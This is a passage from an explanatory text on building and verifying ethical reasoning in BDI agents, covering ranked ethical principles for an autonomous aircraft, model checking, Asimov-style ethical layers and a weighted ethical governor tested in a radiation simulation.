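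With this ordering, saving property can never justify endangering a person, a protection that a weighted sum lacks. Unlike an agent with strict prohibitions, this one can always choose a plan, because it may break a principle when every alternative is worse. But Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a principle, not by how much, so a remote chance of bruising one person would count as worse than certain damage to a power station. Cranefield and colleagues' numerical approach handles that comparison better.

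The researchers verified the agent with model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a stated property always holds. In their scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or disappear at any moment. They proved that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated a principle, every other untried plan violated one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. The scenario was small and the planner was hand-coded, and the researchers left open how well the method would scale.

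The 2016 paper guarantees that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the sensors miss a person in the field, or the planner omits a label, that person may be hurt even though the proof is still valid. Similarly, once the solver has finished its search, no course of action in the tree has a lower total than the one it chose, given the numbers it received. Dennis and colleagues had to create a new agent language with a different reasoning cycle, whereas the solver works with ordinary Jason.

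Neither guarantee covers the ranking or the numbers. Dennis and Fisher distinguish verification, which checks whether the program applies its ethical rules correctly, from validation, which checks whether they are the right rules. To validate the rules, they test scenarios in which people agree on the answer, for example that the aircraft should land on a road only if there is no empty field. Such tests could have exposed the smart home's error before a real fire did. They are less useful for real dilemmas, where people disagree.

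### Separate ethical reasoners

Designers can also leave the agent's plans unchanged and have a separate component check its actions. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues add an ethical layer to a robot's existing control system. In one test, the layer had to stop a person from walking into danger. Its trial code of ethics was Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank protecting humans above obeying them, and obedience above the robot's own survival.

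A model checker examined every way of ranking two or three possible tasks under each law and confirmed that the robot broke the third law only when all the alternatives broke the first or second. Dennis and Fisher stress that this proved the layer followed Asimov's laws but did not show that anyone should want a robot to follow them.

Programmers can build a similar component, called an ethical governor, entirely in Jason, without modifying the interpreter. In one such design, several agents each handle one concern, such as safety or autonomy, and recommend an action with a score. An arbiter agent multiplies each score by its concern's weight and picks the action with the highest result. This separation makes it easy to see which concern prevailed and to replace one agent without rewriting the others. The design guarantees that the arbiter follows its rule, but relying on weights again requires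 the second and third premises. For example, if the safety and autonomy agents recommend different actions, each with a score of 3, weights of 1.2 for safety and 1 for autonomy make the arbiter choose the safety agent's action, by 3.6 to 3.

In a simulation of this governor, a robot protected a person walking around a site with patches of radiation. The safety reasoner favored staying close and giving warnings. The autonomy reasoner favored keeping a distance, especially after the robot had hovered nearby for more than three steps in a row, which the program counted as annoying. Giving autonomy more weight led the person into more radiation. Giving safety more weight made the robot more annoying and reduced the person's independence, but it did not reduce their exposure, because the warnings already scored high enough to be chosen. A designer could run a similar test on the meal robot before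 deciding how often it may refuse a pizza.
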